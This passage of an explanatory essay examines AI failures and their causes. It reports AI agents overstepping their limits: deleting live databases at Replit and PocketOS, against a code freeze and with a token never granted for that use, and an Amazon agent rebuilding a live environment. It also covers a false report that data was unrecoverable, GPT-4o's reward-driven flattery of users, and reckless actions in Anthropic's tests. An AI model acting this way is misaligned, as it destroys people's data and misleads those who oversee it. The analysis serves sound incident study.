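The agent also told Lemkin that the data was gone for good, but he then recovered it himself. SaaStr lists this under "AI Deception and Hallucination", but the same account says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the false claim may have come from missing information rather than deception. Lemkin told Nolan that he should have challenged the claim.

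Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days he announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent had still disobeyed. SaaStr pointed out that the changes still would not truly enforce a freeze.

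### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented destructive incident of 2026 happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published detailed accounts. On Friday 24 April, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found login details that did not match.

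According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent the delete command. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

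Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane questioned it, it said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. It also quoted one of its rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent had arguably followed the letter of that rule. But a sensible engineer would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a live database.

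The agent's main failure was therefore recklessness. It took an irreversible step based on an assumption it could have checked, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. With so much at stake, even a small doubt was reason enough to interrupt Crane for a minute and ask.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system executed it as it would a request from any other program. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added a delay for programs too. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also recovered the data, apparently in full.

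Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he says every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that this one had the widest access possible, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Neither is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab's post also advertises Railway's own tools for agents. But on both accounts, a token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

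Crane stresses that he was using what he considered the best model on the market, because he expected AI companies to say he should have used a better one. The agent's ability made the harm possible, because it could search for a token, work out how Railway's system accepted commands and write a correct command. A weaker agent might have got stuck at the mismatched login.

### Amazon and Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

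Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions attached to an account. According to the company, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon added that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

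Other details make the distinction between user error and AI error less clear. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". After the outage, Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

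Amazon's explanation and its critics' can both be true, because the outage required an agent that chose a drastic repair and permissions that allowed it. Amazon says that the same thing could happen by hand, but to judge the agent, one would need to know how often an engineer with the same permissions would delete a live system to fix it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

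Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal technique in cloud computing and often the quickest way to repair a test system. Kiro may have used a sound method where it wasn't appropriate. Without its instructions and logs, outsiders cannot tell whether it misread the request, ignored a limit or did not recognize that the system was live.

Even the number of incidents is in dispute. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March, Amazon disputed another report, about outages on its shopping site. It said that AI was involved in only one of them, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first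 cited "Gen-AI assisted changes", but someone later deleted the reference.

### The update that flattered its users

A chatbot can fail at scale even without access to anyone's files. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

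*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the cause. The training reward combined several weighted signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

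frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

When the main signal has 70% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.69 and the frank answer scores 0.68. Training then makes flattery more common, even though the main signal still measures the same thing and gives the frank answer a higher score.

Of the incidents described here, this is the clearest case of a wrong objective. OpenAI's written guidelines told its models not to be sycophantic, but the training reward had come to favour sycophancy. The model did not misunderstand its users, and limiting its access would not have helped. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

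People at OpenAI also made a poor decision when they released the update. It had done well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had used approval as a proxy in training and then relied partly on approval to check the result, so the check had the same flaw as the training. The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

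### Permissions or judgement

| Incident | Did the system misread the request? | Did it disregard an instruction? | Did it choose reckless means? | Would tighter permissions have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably not | Yes, the code freeze | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No, but it misjudged what its command would affect | At least the purpose of one | Yes | Yes |
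| Kiro, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently | Yes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No sign of it | Its developer's guidelines | Not applicable | No |

Excessive permissions explain how much damage the three agents did better than they explain why the agents acted as they did. A careful engineer with the same access would probably not have deleted a live database to fix a login problem, although the agent could not have deleted it without that access. Companies can usually change permissions in an afternoon, whereas nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably careful, so it makes sense to restrict permissions first.

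Crane argues that written rules cannot be the only protection, because a model may not follow them. He says the systems that agents connect to should enforce the limits. For example, a hosting company could require a confirmation that the agent cannot give, such as a reply from the customer's phone. Like the hardware circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 only after its accidents, this protection would not depend on the software working correctly.

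Such limits have drawbacks. An agent that cannot change a live system cannot repair one overnight, and a customer who has to approve every step may start approving steps without reading them. As agents get better, their owners will be tempted to give them more freedom, and more will then depend on the agents' judgement.

Developers sometimes switch off safeguards to test what happens without them. One such test led to a security incident in July 2026 that involved OpenAI models and the AI company Hugging Face.

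### Do failures grow with capability?

In 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had compiled a history of AI failures, predicted that they would become steadily more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. Incidents like the one at PocketOS seem to support this prediction, since no AI system of 2016 could have done what that agent did. But "more frequent" can refer to the total number of failures or the number per task, and public records are a poor measure of failures per task.

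The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI. It lists the Replit deletion as entry 1152 (*SaaStr*) and the PocketOS incident as entry 1469 (*Railway API*). The two events were 40 weeks apart. If the database numbers its entries in order, it added about 317 in roughly that time, or eight a week. Some of those entries may describe older events, and the database leaves out uses of AI that went well.

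The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

Judged only by the number of reported failures, agents can seem to be getting worse while their failure rate is falling. Suppose that in a year people use agents three times as much, and journalists and customers become 1.5 times as likely to report a failure. If the failure rate stayed the same, there would be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as many reports. If the number of reports only doubles, the failure rate must have fallen to 2 / 4.5, or about 44%, of what it was.

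Public reports can also undercount failures, because most companies would never mention a near miss in public. David Loker, a vice-president at the software company CodeRabbit, told Fortune about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. The code would have brought down the live database, but CodeRabbit didn't release it, so there was no outage to report.

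Entries can also be wrong about causes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from another public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that blames the agent for misinterpreting a routine task. In Crane's account, the agent guessed what its own command would affect, rather than misinterpreting the task. The summary also describes significant data loss, but Railway recovered the data. A count of misunderstandings based on such summaries would include at least one doubtful case.

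The databases therefore do not show whether agents fail more often per task. They better support Yampolskiy's prediction that failures will become more serious, because they contain well-documented cases of a kind of harm that weaker systems could not have caused. But this harm is partly a result of access, since an agent can delete a company's records only if somebody thinks it capable enough to be given access to them.

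### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Developers can measure the failure rate directly because they know how many tests they ran. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin on essentially every measure it had. It also says that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

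The card explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide's skill takes them on harder climbs (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at software engineering and cybersecurity, and people let it work with less supervision. A risk report from Anthropic adds that these skills also made it better at getting around restrictions.

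The comparison between Mythos Preview and an experienced climbing guide works for risk, but it overstates the evidence that the model was careful. People trust an experienced guide who has led many real climbs with their own life also at stake. The evidence that Mythos Preview was careful came mostly from tests over a much shorter time.

In those tests, destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the card. *Overview* does not treat the problem as solved, and calls the card's two claims its central paradox. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model still did all the overeager things that earlier models did, but reportedly less often than ever.

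In one example from the card, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped all the similar evaluations, including other people's, although its instructions included a specific warning to be careful about this. Anthropic calls behaviour reckless when a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety limits, and says the word implies nothing about the model's reasoning. That is sensible, because an observer usually cannot see why an agent ignored a warning.

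The trend did not continue steadily in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's conduct as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's, and better than every other earlier Claude model's. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

These are a company's assessments of its own products, although Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to call a new model its riskiest. A more serious concern is that the tests might miss a hidden problem. Anthropic concluded in its risk report that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, because its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued a wrong objective. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has questioned the assessment's reliability. It also thinks that reliability is not yet critical, because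 models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

The guide's paradox is easy to reproduce with numbers. The expected loss from a system is

expected loss = number of tasks × failure rate × loss per failure

Suppose a company gives an early agent 1,000 small tasks and later gives a better agent 100,000 tasks, many of them important. The better agent fails at a tenth of the rate, but each failure costs a hundred times as much.

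| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Loss per failure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Better agent | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second agent is ten times more reliable, but its total loss is a thousand times larger. This is partly because it does more tasks, but the expected loss per task also rises, from $1 to $10. The total would fall back to $1,000 only if the second agent failed no more than once in a million tasks.

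The company may still be right to use the better agent despite the larger loss. If each of the 100,000 tasks is worth $50 to the company, the agent earns $5 million and loses $1 million. But the loss may fall on someone else, as it did on the car rental firms that had never heard of Cursor or Railway.

The fall from 25% to 0.8% in Anthropic's figures is about a 31-fold reduction. By the same calculation, even if the failure rate in real use fell as much, total harm would rise if the number of tasks multiplied by the average harm per failure grew more than 31-fold. That could happen quickly if a company moved its agents from drafting code to running live systems.

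Averages are also least reliable for the failures that matter most, which is why the proposed Genie coefficient would weight each failure by its harm. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so its developer would probably see a perfect record. Customers who gave the same agent 100,000 similar tasks should expect about ten disasters.
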